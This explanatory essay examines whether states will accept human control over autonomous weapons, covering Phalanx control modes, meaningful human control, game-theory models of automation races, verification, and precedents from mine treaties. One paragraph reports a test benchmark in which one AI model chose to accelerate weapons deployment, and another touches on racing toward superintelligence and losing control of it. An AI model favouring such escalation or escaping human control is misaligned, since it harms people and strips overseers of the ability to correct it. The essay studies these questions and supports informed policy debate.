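# Human control of weapons where automation is already in use: will states and militaries accept it?

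## What human control means and where weapons already react first

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Navies have had guns that fit this description since 1980 because anti-ship missiles can arrive faster than a crew can deal with them. Since 2013, campaigners and many governments have asked for an international rule to keep such weapons under human control. States discuss this in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a Turkish news report.

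Whether governments and armed forces will accept a rule requiring human control is hard to predict, because the demand for control came after the automation. Air-defence crews already let machines choose targets and fire because a person is often too slow. Putting the person back may lose the seconds that the armed forces bought the machine to save. In the joint statement *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots urged states to act before autonomous weapons become entrenched in military practice, but in missile defence that happened decades ago. But "human control" can mean several different restraints, and some of them don't slow the weapon's reaction.

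### One gun, run three ways

An autonomous weapon is defined by what it does, so a gun with a radar and a fixed set of rules can qualify, with or without artificial intelligence, while a drone whose pilot picks each target and fires does not. The person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) attributes this directly to letting sensors and preset target descriptions trigger the attack.

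A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions, which a person must then approve. It speeds up the earlier parts of the decision cycle, which runs from detecting something to acting on it and includes any human review. An autonomous weapon can run the whole cycle.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun on American warships, shows how a crew can share the cycle with a machine. The U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021) dates the gun's first installation to 1980, on the USS Coral Sea. Phalanx is the inner layer of a ship's defence, used against missiles and aircraft that have got past the other layers. It searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks targets, fires at them, and then assesses whether it has destroyed them. At 4,500 rounds a minute, it would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 20 seconds.

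In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, but only the operator can fire the gun. This is human approval, often called a "human in the loop". In automatic mode, the computer picks the threat and opens fire by itself, but the operator can use an override to stop it. This is a human veto, or a "human on the loop". If the crew left the console or the gun had no override, nobody would have any role in the engagement beyond switching the gun on.

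Approval and veto differ most when the operator responds too late. A gun that needs approval won't fire in time to stop the missile from reaching the ship, while one that fires unless vetoed will already have fired, perhaps at a friendly helicopter. Crews can switch the same gun between these modes, so a rule has to govern how they operate weapons rather than sort weapons by type.

### What makes control meaningful

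The term "meaningful human control" entered the debate with *Killer Robots* (2013) by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law. Article 36 was responding to its own government. A minister had told Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control, while the Ministry of Defence had written in its doctrine that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors was a small technical step and could be legal. Article 36 complained that nobody had defined "control", so the promise excluded very little.

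*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses a thought experiment that shows why the word "meaningful" matters. A person in a room presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires every shot but controls nothing, because they know nothing about the target or the consequences. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) describes much the same case and concludes that having a person "in" or "on" the loop does not by itself guarantee meaningful control.

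According to the Article 36 papers and later academic work, the person in the room lacks information, time, the power to intervene, and accountability.

Information covers the area of the attack, why the machine suggested this object, and the weapon's expected effects. Article 36 (2016) added that a commander needs to understand the technology itself and know which objects the sensors will take for a target, including objects nobody meant to hit. In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini translate this into two demands on designers. The operator must be able to make sense of the data the machine is processing, and the machine must be able to give a reason for its proposal in terms a person can follow. They conceded in 2019 that weapons built on deep neural networks could not reliably meet either demand.

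The person controlling a weapon needs enough time to form a judgement. They also have to make that judgement close enough to the strike that the facts behind it are still true, because information about who is in a street goes out of date in minutes.

The power to intervene means having both a working way to stop the weapon and the authority to stop it. Article 36 tied this to the law of war, which already requires those who decide on an attack to cancel or suspend it in certain circumstances.

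Accountability means that someone answers for the result, and Article 36 extended this from the commander to the people who build and maintain the system. The concern is a gap in criminal law. After an unlawful strike, the commander can blame the machine's unpredictability and the manufacturer can blame the commander's orders, and a court that must find intent or knowledge may find that no one had either. Accountability also depends on the other parts of human control. An operator who had two seconds and no independent information can take the blame for a strike they could hardly have prevented.

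How much of each part is enough is harder to settle. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics, asked that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that no army has ever fought this way. Soldiers have fired at places they could not see since the catapult, and nobody can call back a stone from a sling. They preferred to require enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, together with proper testing and training. They are right about the history, and a definition that rules out even the sling would be useless for telling new weapons from old ones. But whoever applies their standard decides how much is "enough", and that is usually the armed force that wants to use the weapon. Article 36 had never claimed to settle the quantity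 either, and presented "meaningful" as a marker for something that states still had to negotiate.

Article 36 chose the individual "attack" as the unit a person must control. In law, an attack may include several shots at several objects, so a commander may approve an attack on a column of tanks without approving each shell. But a machine may not go on from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement. Article 36 foresaw that autonomy would tempt armed forces to define an "attack" so broadly that it covered a whole district for a whole day. A single approval would then satisfy the wording while protecting almost no one.

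### Restraints that cost seconds, and restraints that need not

Approving each engagement always takes some of the time available for a decision, whereas a commander sets limits on use before activating the weapon. These limits restrict the type of target, the area, the duration or the number of engagements. Article 36 argued in 2016 that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation make the outcome less predictable and so reduce control. Open sea is simpler than a town, so a commander may be better informed about a large area at sea than a small one on land.

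A worked example shows what is at stake for a ship under missile attack. All the values are illustrative and describe no particular ship or missile. The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is fairly close. With heights in metres, the distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see it is roughly

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height).

For a radar 20 m above the water and a missile flying at 5 m, this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km. Suppose the ship's interceptor flies at 900 m/s and must meet the missile 5 km out, and that detection and tracking take 10 seconds. The time left for a person is the missile's flight time from 27.6 km to 5 km, minus those 10 seconds and the interceptor's flight time.

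| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's flight from 27.6 km to 5 km | 75.5 s | 26.6 s |
| Detection and tracking | 10 s | 10 s |
| Interceptor's flight to 5 km | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| Left for a person | about 60 s | about 11 s |

In a minute, an operator can probably compare the track with known air traffic and ask a superior. In eleven seconds, an operator who is already paying attention can look at the screen and decide. If four of the faster missiles arrived together, a single operator would have less than three seconds for each. If the captain wants room for a second shot, the first interceptor must meet the missile 10 km out. The operator then still has about 38 seconds to decide on the slower missile but no time for the faster one, so requiring approval would mean giving up the first shot at the faster missile.

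The time available for human review depends partly on what a navy is willing to pay for sensors. A radar at 30 m instead of 20 m would add about five seconds against the faster missile, and a radar on an aircraft would add many more.

Limits on use take up none of the eleven seconds, because the captain sets them beforehand. The captain can restrict automatic fire to the direction of the open sea, to objects approaching above a certain speed, and to the hours when an attack is likely. The gun would then not fire at a missile from a direction the limits exclude, but the captain can weigh that risk in advance, with charts and advisers at hand. Article 36 noted as early as 2013 that the case for the lawfulness of ship-mounted anti-missile guns rests on the operator understanding what the sensor reacts to and controlling where and for how long it operates. The United States, whose standard asks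 for "appropriate levels of human judgment", likewise does not require a person to approve each engagement.

Do such limits amount to human control? Horowitz and Scharre think they can, when a person chooses the rules of engagement, decides to activate the system and watches it with the power to switch it off. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, are stricter. They arrange human involvement on a scale:

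1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks within a mission that people defined beforehand, with no further involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the top two levels the rule and permit lower ones only as exceptions that states agree on. They suggest level 4 for Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which all defend people against incoming missiles or shells. They consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful control. They also criticise a Dutch proposal that places control in the planning stage, because a weapon may search an area for a long time, and many civilians may enter that area after the commander makes the plan.

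Their objection is strongest on land. Limits on use depend on the facts a commander relied on when activating the weapon, and those facts can change before impact. For a gun that fires out to sea at objects moving at several hundred metres per second, few relevant facts will change in an hour, but over a road they may change in a minute. Limits on use therefore look like a real form of control in the first setting, but a doubtful one in the second unless they are very tight.

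### Where machines already react first

Air and missile defence is the oldest and largest class. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries in 2015 with defensive systems that engage targets on their own under human supervision, on ships, vehicles and land bases. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, cites a broader estimate that 89 states operate some kind of air defence. Designers began to automate these systems in the 1960s, when crews could not react fast enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles. Bode finds, from a catalogue of such systems, that the operator often has only a couple of seconds to decide.

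Vehicle protection systems do the same job at much shorter range, shooting at rockets and missiles just before they hit a tank. A rocket travelling at 300 m/s covers 150 m in half a second. Nobody can approve or veto a shot in that time, so any human control must come from limits on use, such as a rule that crews switch the system off when their own infantry are close.

Loitering munitions are expendable aircraft that circle over an area, find a target and dive into it. At least 15 militaries have them, according to Bode. The anti-personnel models she and a colleague examined can stay up for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 km. Manufacturers mostly describe them as weapons with a person in or on the loop, but many appear to have a latent ability to attack without one. This is hard to check from outside, as the Turkish Kargu-2 shows. A panel of United Nations experts reported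 in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it autonomously in 2020. The manufacturer replied that an operator carries out every mission, although it had earlier advertised an autonomous mode.

Drones with automatic terminal guidance automate less. A pilot picks the target, and software steers the drone over the last stretch, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. As long as the software only tracks the object the pilot chose, a person has approved the engagement. If it can lose that object and pick another, the drone is an autonomous weapon for the last part of its flight.

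The argument from speed is stronger for some of these classes than for others. A ship's crew under missile attack cannot control how long it has to respond. A loitering munition can circle for hours, so there is usually time for a person to approve the strike if the radio link holds. An armed force that cites missile defence as its reason for refusing to require human approval for any weapon is applying its strongest case to weapons for which the argument is much weaker.

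### Two ways a rule could fail

One possible failure is that states openly reject human control because they think its drawbacks are too great. Horowitz and Scharre expected states to reject any definition that would outlaw weapons armed forces now use without controversy, and they had supervised defensive systems in mind. Amoroso and Tamburrini hoped that negotiated exceptions for those systems would prevent this.

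A government openly rejects a restraint when it publicly acts against the restraint itself, for example by voting against it, blocking consensus, entering a formal reservation, or adopting a national rule that permits what the restraint would forbid. Rejection has to be judged separately for each class of weapon, since a government that asks for an exception for missile defence but accepts human approval for loitering munitions has rejected very little. Refusing a treaty is also different from refusing control, because a government may dislike the legal form and still write equivalent limits into its own orders.

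The other failure is hollowing out, in which a state keeps the requirement of human control in words but removes the information, time or authority a person would need to change the outcome. This can happen without bad faith. Bode argues that decades of design choices, each made for speed or workload, have turned operators from active controllers into supervisors, and that states have come to treat this reduced role as appropriate without ever deciding to. She sees the same change now in decision-support systems, where a person formally takes every decision but has less time for each and tends to trust the machine's proposal.

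To detect whether human control has been hollowed out, one has to look at cases where the machine was wrong. If an armed force inserts false targets into an exercise and the operators stop hardly any of them, their approval or veto is meaningless, whatever the manual requires. A high approval rate proves much less, because the machine may have been right. Limits on use need a separate check to see whether they ever exclude something the weapon could otherwise do. For example, a six-hour limit on a munition that can fly for at most six hours restricts nothing. Armed forces seldom publish such records, so outsiders mostly have to ask how many seconds the operator had to decide, what the operator could see apart from the machine's recommendation, and whether the operator could refuse without someone else's permission.

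## Theory: when a military gains or loses by waiting for a person

A government may want human control and still refuse to require it, because it fears that its rivals won't. The argument behind this fear has three premises:

1. The side with the faster decision cycle tends to win.
2. Rivals will not slow their weapons down so that a person can review each engagement.
3. Nobody can verify whether they do.

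If all three hold, a state that waits for its operators fights at a disadvantage and gets nothing in return. So it automates, its rivals notice and automate further, and they may all end up with weapons none of them wanted.

The belief that speed wins owes much to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A pilot who completes the cycle faster keeps changing the situation, so the opponent's responses are always out of date. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes this idea as part of AI's appeal to armed forces. In 2015 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, talked about operating at "machine speed", which Horowitz explains as completing the cycle faster than an opponent.

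Work said in 2016 that the United States would not give machines lethal authority, except in areas where action has to be faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how best to compete. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, take this as a sign that even a reluctant government may follow a less reluctant one. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, want autonomous weapons banned and belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They also expect these weapons to spread easily, because autonomy is mostly software, which people can copy or steal. The number of countries with armed drones rose from two to ten between 2001 and 2016, and Altmann and Sauer think any country that develops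 such drones could build a crude autonomous version.

This might end in combat too fast for people to control. Chinese scholars call that a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call it "hyperwar", according to CNAS (2021).

### The race as a game

Suppose two states each choose between waiting for a person and automating, and neither knows what the other will choose. The illustrative numbers below show how good each outcome is for each state.

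| | B waits | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A automates | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by waiting. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by waiting. A therefore does better by automating, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both automate and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

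*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, presents autonomous weapons in this form. A defence minister must choose between limits and rapid deployment, and the worst outcome is to accept limits while the rival secretly builds swarms. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit. The scenario describes the limits as verifiable but lets the rival break them in secret. Without that secrecy there would be no dilemma, since each side could make its own restraint depend on the other's.

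The table also leaves out accidents. An automated weapon may shoot down a friendly aircraft or an airliner, or start a fight that nobody ordered. Let c be the expected loss from such accidents to a state that automates alone, so that it gets 4 − c instead of 4. If c is greater than 1, the state gets less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, so neither state gains by automating first, and mutual restraint is stable.

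But mutual automation is also stable, because a state that waits while its rival automates gets 1 instead of 2. Which outcome occurs depends on how much each state trusts the other to wait. If A thinks B will wait with probability p, A expects 3p + (1 − p) from waiting and (4 − c)p + 2(1 − p) from automating. Waiting is better for A when p is greater than 1/c. That threshold is two-thirds when c = 1.5 and one-quarter when c = 4.

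The effect of a danger also depends on whether it arises when one side automates or when both do. Some dangers arise only when two automated forces meet, so they reduce what each side gets when both automate but don't reduce the advantage of automating alone. The next table shows what happens when an expected loss of 1.5 applies only when one side automates, only when both do, or in both cases.

| Cost of automating alone | Cost to each when both automate | Stable outcomes |
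|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Both automate |
| 1.5 | 0 | Both wait, or both automate |
| 0 | 1.5 | One automates and the other waits |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Both wait |

The third row is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Here a state gains by convincing its rival that it has already automated and can't turn back. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) argues that automation could make nuclear threats more credible in this way, and *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) treats algorithms, like laws, as a way for a government to commit itself in advance to costly action. A government might therefore remove the person on purpose, because a threat is easier to believe when nobody can call it off. Promising faster human review would not change that government's mind. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that inflexible commitments can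 lead to uncontrolled escalation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a two-state game to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its logic resembles the second and fourth rows, but the feared cost is losing control of the AI itself, a much larger disaster than a weapon misfiring. The simplifications the paper lists include having only two players, giving them a single yes-or-no choice, and taking the cost as given. The weapons game above makes the same simplifications, and the number of players matters a good deal. With c = 2, a state facing one rival needs to be 50% sure that the rival will wait. If it faces five rivals who decide independently, and just one that doesn't wait would put it at a disadvantage, it needs to be about 87% sure of each.

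### How much speed is worth

The advantage of being the only side to automate, 4 against 3 in the game, depends on how much a faster reaction helps. According to Altmann and Sauer, an aircraft that needs no radio link loses no time waiting for commands, and one without a pilot can make turns that a human body could not endure. A faster reaction matters a great deal in a dogfight between drones or in missile defence, but much less for a loitering munition.

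Fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat, as Horowitz pointed out in NTI's *Risky Business*. Boyd's cycle includes orienting, which means making sense of what one has seen, and a force that rushes this step may act on a false picture. The premise may still hold, because a machine may orient better than a tired operator, but an armed force has to measure a machine's accuracy as well as its speed.

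A force can also automate one part of the cycle to leave more time for another. Horowitz gives the example of missile warning, where software that recognises a launch sooner gives leaders longer to think. On a ship under missile attack, faster detection can likewise give the operator more time to decide. Under competitive pressure, the captain may still use that time to fire earlier, but the technology does not require this. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk, accordingly treats greater speed and reduced human control as two separate characteristics of autonomous weapons.

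Altmann and Sauer worry that the technology is easy to copy, but easy copying also shortens the time in which a state benefits from being the only one to automate. They doubt that a technological lead would last, since rivals can steal the software. A government that expects its rival to catch up within a year should compare a payoff of 4 for one year and 2 a year for many years afterward with a 3 every year. A short lead therefore favors restraint between patient rivals, but not between states that expect to fight within the year.

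### Do commanders want to let go?

Horowitz doubts that armed forces will hand over control as readily as the race argument implies. He writes that militaries want weapons that work, and one with serious safety flaws doesn't. They also like full control over their weapons, especially the most destructive ones, and leaders dislike limiting their own options when a conflict might escalate. He calls the difficulty of fully testing AI in critical systems a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Altmann and Sauer partly agree. Citing Scharre, they write that machines could destroy their own side's forces faster than anyone could step in, which gives armed forces a reason to keep people involved.

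These are reasons to think that, in the game, c is high and commanders know it, though they may not know it at the right time. Horowitz describes three stages in users' trust of a military technology. At first they expect more of it than it can do and stop looking for its errors. After some disappointments they trust it too little, and with experience their expectations come to match its performance. Restraint is therefore least likely to hold in the first stage, when the weapon is least reliable but its users think accidents are rare.

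Armies have also kept slower weapons for too long. Horowitz gives the example of the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose leading generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though repeating rifles were mature by the start of the war. Military caution can evidently delay the adoption of a faster weapon, but according to the research he cites, this delay probably hurt the Union Army's performance.

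The claim that commanders want control also leaves open whose control is meant. An autocrat who fears a coup may trust machines more than soldiers. Horowitz notes that a few loyalists at a central command post could run large robotic units, whereas a squadron of pilots might turn its weapons on the regime. The ruler would gain control, but fewer people could refuse to carry out an unlawful attack. So the desire for control supports human approval mainly where leaders trust their officers. This desire is also weaker in a state that is losing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that weaker states losing ground might find automation attractive even for nuclear decisions.

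### Machines that react to each other

Altmann and Sauer worry most about two automated forces meeting. They imagine swarms of drones from two hostile states close together during a crisis. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, because whichever side is hit first may lose its drones. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, or a sudden turn by one drone, could set off a shot and then a counter-attack. The two states cannot test beforehand how their swarms would interact, because neither will share its software with the other.

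Two rules that each look cautious can combine badly. Suppose each side programs its swarm to answer an attack with 1.2 times the force it has just met. After one reply from each side, the force has grown by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44. If each such round takes two seconds, the fighting is about 38 times as intense after 20 seconds, when an officer may only just have understood the first alert. If one side instead answers with 0.8 times the force, each round multiplies the force by 0.96 and the fight dies down. A state can therefore reduce the danger on its own, without adding any delay, by capping how strongly its weapons respond. But it must set the cap without knowing how strongly the other side's weapons will respond, and a low cap weakens its defense if the attack turns out to be real.

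Altmann and Sauer found cases in commerce where interacting programs did things their owners never intended. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to bring down stock prices in New York until circuit breakers, which suspend trading automatically, halted the slide. Writing in Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre points out that battlefields have no such breakers and warns of a "flash war". We can't infer from these commercial cases how often weapons would behave this way, because drones run out of fuel and ammunition, while a price can keep rising.

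The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has proposed circuit breakers for military AI, modelled on those that stock markets introduced after 2010. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, but Altmann and Sauer note that no authority has similar power over states. If only one side pauses its weapons, that side again gets the worst outcome in the game. The breaker works only if both sides adopt it, or if a state's drones hold fire during a pause but continue to evade. Altmann and Sauer also considered an agreement among leading powers to keep swarms apart and not target nuclear weapons, but thought the loss of capability would make it unacceptable.

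The danger of a flash war belongs in the third row of the table because Altmann and Sauer say it doesn't arise against an adversary without autonomous weapons. It makes mutual automation worse for everyone, but doesn't by itself stop a state from wanting to automate alone. For mutual restraint to last, a state must also expect to suffer consequences for accidents it causes while its rival still waits for a person.

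### Why human control is hard to verify

Inspectors can count missiles and measure their size, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a person's approval before attacking. The same drone can work either way, and Altmann and Sauer suggest that the difference may be one checkbox on a screen. No state would let foreigners read the software that runs its weapons, and even if one did, it could remove the approval requirement minutes after the inspectors left.

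Altmann and Sauer therefore propose checking compliance afterwards. States would fit their weapons with a "glass box", which, unlike an aircraft's black box, has a design known to everyone. Shortly before each engagement, the system would save the sensor data and the operator's commands. The state would keep this record, while the box stored the time and a hash, a short code computed from the record. If anyone altered the record, it would no longer match the hash. A state that suspected another of a breach could ask for the record, which would go encrypted to an international monitoring body.

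Such a record would be good evidence of how many seconds passed between the machine's proposal and the operator's approval, which matters for hollowing out, but poor evidence of whether the operator was thinking. The hash guards only against later changes, so a state could still write software that generates the approval automatically, or field some weapons without a box. A human veto is even harder to check than approval, because an operator who agrees with the machine does nothing, and an operator who isn't paying attention also does nothing. Limits on use are easier to check in one respect, because others can see the damage from a strike outside the permitted area.

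How good does verification have to be? Suppose the two states play the original prisoner's dilemma again and again, and each waits until it catches the other cheating and then automates for good. Cheating once brings a gain of 1, since the cheat gets 4 instead of 3. If the other side finds out, the cheat gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round. Let v be the chance of detection and δ the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. Restraint pays when

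v × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or v ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

With δ = 0.9, an 11% chance of detection is enough. With δ = 0.6 the chance has to be 67%, and below 0.5 even certain detection is not enough. So imperfect records might sustain an agreement between states that expect decades of uneasy peace, but they would do little to keep a government in the agreement if it expects a decisive war next year. The calculation also assumes that nobody makes a false accusation, which is optimistic when one side holds the evidence and the other can't inspect it directly.

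Horowitz suggests a more modest measure, an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would give states a forum to share information about the systems they deploy, to keep accidents from escalating. The agreement would not prove that a state keeps a person in control, but a state could join without letting others inspect its software.

### When approval pays for one commander

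A commander choosing how to run an air-defence system tonight faces a narrower problem than a government does. Human approval prevents some mistaken shots, but the delay lets some attacks through. It pays when

q·e·d·F > (1 − q)·m·M.

On the left, q is the share of radar tracks that are harmless, e is the rate at which the machine would fire on a harmless track, d is the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and F is the loss from each error. On the right, 1 − q is the share of tracks that are attacks, m is the added share of attacks that get through because of the delay, and M is the loss from each attack that gets through.

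Take e = 0.01, d = 0.5, F = 200, m = 0.05 and M = 100, all of them invented for the example. The results for 1,000 tracks are:

| | Mostly harmless traffic (q = 0.9) | Mass attack (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tracks | 900 | 100 |
| Machine would fire on | 9 | 1 |
| Reviewer catches | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss avoided | 900 | 100 |
| Attacking tracks | 100 | 900 |
| Added attacks that get through | 5 | 45 |
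| Loss from delay | 500 | 4,500 |

In the first case, requiring approval brings an expected gain of 0.9 per track and an expected loss of 0.5. In the second, the gain is 0.1 and the loss is 4.5. The gain and loss are equal when there are five harmless tracks for every attack. In a calm period, with one attack in a thousand tracks, the gain is about 200 times the loss. A commander therefore takes a risk for almost no benefit by leaving a system on automatic through weeks of quiet, but may lose the ship by insisting on approval during a mass attack.

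The other values also change with the situation. In a mass attack, d falls because a reviewer has less time for each track, and m rises because tracks wait in a queue. If d dropped to 0.1 and m rose to 0.2, approval would lose by 0.18 to 2, even at q = 0.9. But jamming, debris and friendly aircraft returning home may also cause the machine to make mistakes. If half the tracks are harmless and the machine would fire on one in ten of those, approval wins again with the original d and m, by 5 to 2.5. Reviewers can also mistakenly refuse to fire at a real attack, and an estimate of m has to include those refusals.

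A commander can treat tracks differently. Limits on use can confine automatic fire to directions where q is low and require a person's approval near civilian air routes, where most tracks are harmless. The choice is difficult when calm turns to attack, because the commander has to choose the mode before knowing q. The first missile of a surprise attack arrives when nearly every track has been harmless for weeks.

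For a loitering munition, m is the share of targets that escape while someone reviews the strike. If the munition can keep the target in view, m is close to zero, and requiring approval is worthwhile if the reviewer catches any errors at all. If jamming has cut the link, m is close to 1, because the munition cannot fire without an answer. Requiring approval may still be right, since a military usually loses far less when a truck escapes than when a ship sinks.

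F is partly a moral and political choice. An armed force that counts only its own losses might put F at 20 instead of 200, and waiting for approval would then be worthwhile only with at least 50 harmless tracks per attack. If shooting down a neutral aircraft could start a war, F might be 2,000, and one harmless track for every two attacks would be enough to make waiting worthwhile. Governments influence F when they decide whom to punish and whom to compensate after an accident. A commander who will never be held responsible for shooting down an airliner has less reason to wait than the country does.

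### Questions for evidence

None of these models measures how large the losses are. Horowitz writes that AI has entered nuclear systems too recently for anyone to assess its effect on stability from evidence. For conventional weapons, researchers can at least study accidents and run experiments to estimate how many machine errors a reviewer catches. Even good estimates would not be enough to predict what a government will do, because it acts on the accident rate it expects and on what it thinks its rival is doing.

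The two-state game also gives each state only two choices, but a real government has the third option of announcing human approval and then giving its operators one second per decision. It would lose almost no speed and would avoid the criticism that open refusal brings. As long as nobody can check, this looks better to a self-interested government than either honest restraint or open rejection. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect human control in name only wherever the public demands human control and the armed forces prize speed. Whether officers would go along with it depends on how much they themselves value real control, which cannot be worked out from the payoffs in the game.

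## History: limits accepted on mines and on nuclear launch

Long before they had drones, governments had to decide how much a weapon may do without a person. A mine explodes without anyone's order, and a nuclear missile can cross the world in half an hour. The limits states accepted on these weapons give some evidence of which restraints they will tolerate. The recent history of mines also shows how some states responded when a threat returned.

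### Sea mines in 1907

A contact mine is the crudest kind of autonomous weapon because it explodes when any ship strikes it, whether a battleship or a ferry. Mines that broke loose during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking merchant ships and fishing boats after the fighting ended.

Governments conceded in the preamble to *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) that they could not forbid such mines, so they restricted them. An unanchored mine had to become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it. An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose, and a torpedo once it had missed. These limits on use shorten the time during which the weapon is dangerous, but they don't delay the explosion when an enemy ship strikes the mine.

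The other articles were much weaker. The convention banned mining an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships, so a navy could still do so if it named a military purpose as well. Navies had to announce dangerous areas only when military needs allowed. States whose mines did not yet comply promised to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention applied only if every state in the war had joined. Russia is not among the signatories listed in the American proclamation of the treaty, *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), so the convention did not formally bind anyone in the First World War.

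The 1907 convention on naval mines has never strictly applied in any war since it was signed, according to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history of the treaty. It also does not cover modern influence mines, which can be triggered by a ship's magnetism or noise, without contact. The same history concludes that the convention nevertheless influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. That influence is a modest success. A rule on autonomous weapons could develop a similar gap if engineers find designs that its wording does not cover, as they did with mine triggers.

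### A time limit for land mines

States set numerical limits based on the same idea in the CCW's *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), which covers anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery. At most 10% of these mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that permanently disables it, such as a battery that runs down. With both mechanisms, at most one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

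If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain intact after 30 days, but no more than 10 may still work after 120. If the self-destruct mechanism fails as often as the protocol allows, the back-up may fail in only 1% of the remaining mines, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Designers can aim for such a low failure rate because the back-up is the battery running out, which makes a mine that needs power harmless even if everything else in it has broken.

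The protocol also has exceptions. Soldiers who lay mines by hand may use ones that never expire if they mark, fence and watch the area and clear the mines before leaving. If the enemy drives them out, they are released from these duties, and the enemy must protect civilians from the mines as far as feasible. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruct or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible", probably because armies thought they needed those mines more. States could also delay compliance for older anti-personnel mines by up to nine years.

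The United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996* lists 106 parties. They meet every year and report on what they have done, but nobody inspects them. Outsiders can still learn something from the mines themselves. If deminers keep finding live ones long after the 120 days, the manufacturer or the army should have to explain why.

### The 1997 ban and the states that left it

Many governments thought the 1996 rules too weak, and in 1997 they agreed on the Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines set off by a person's presence or contact. It still allows a soldier who sees an enemy to set off a charge by remote control. For this class of weapon, the treaty therefore has nearly the same effect as requiring human approval for each explosion, which makes it the closest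 precedent for the rule campaigners want on autonomous weapons.

Delval and Rogers (2025) point out in *Legality and Reality* that the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines. The United States, China, India and Israel never joined the treaty, according to the American Society of International Law. Russia didn't either. Abramson (2026) writes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the United States stayed out because it said it still needed the banned mines on the Korean peninsula. Even so, the treaty had 166 parties by 2025.

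On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly backed withdrawal from the Ottawa Treaty. They cited a growing military threat to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus, according to Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines*. Finland's prime minister backed withdrawal in April. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives notice. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, and MAG, a mine-clearance charity, gave 10 January 2026 as Finland's date and 20 February as Poland's.

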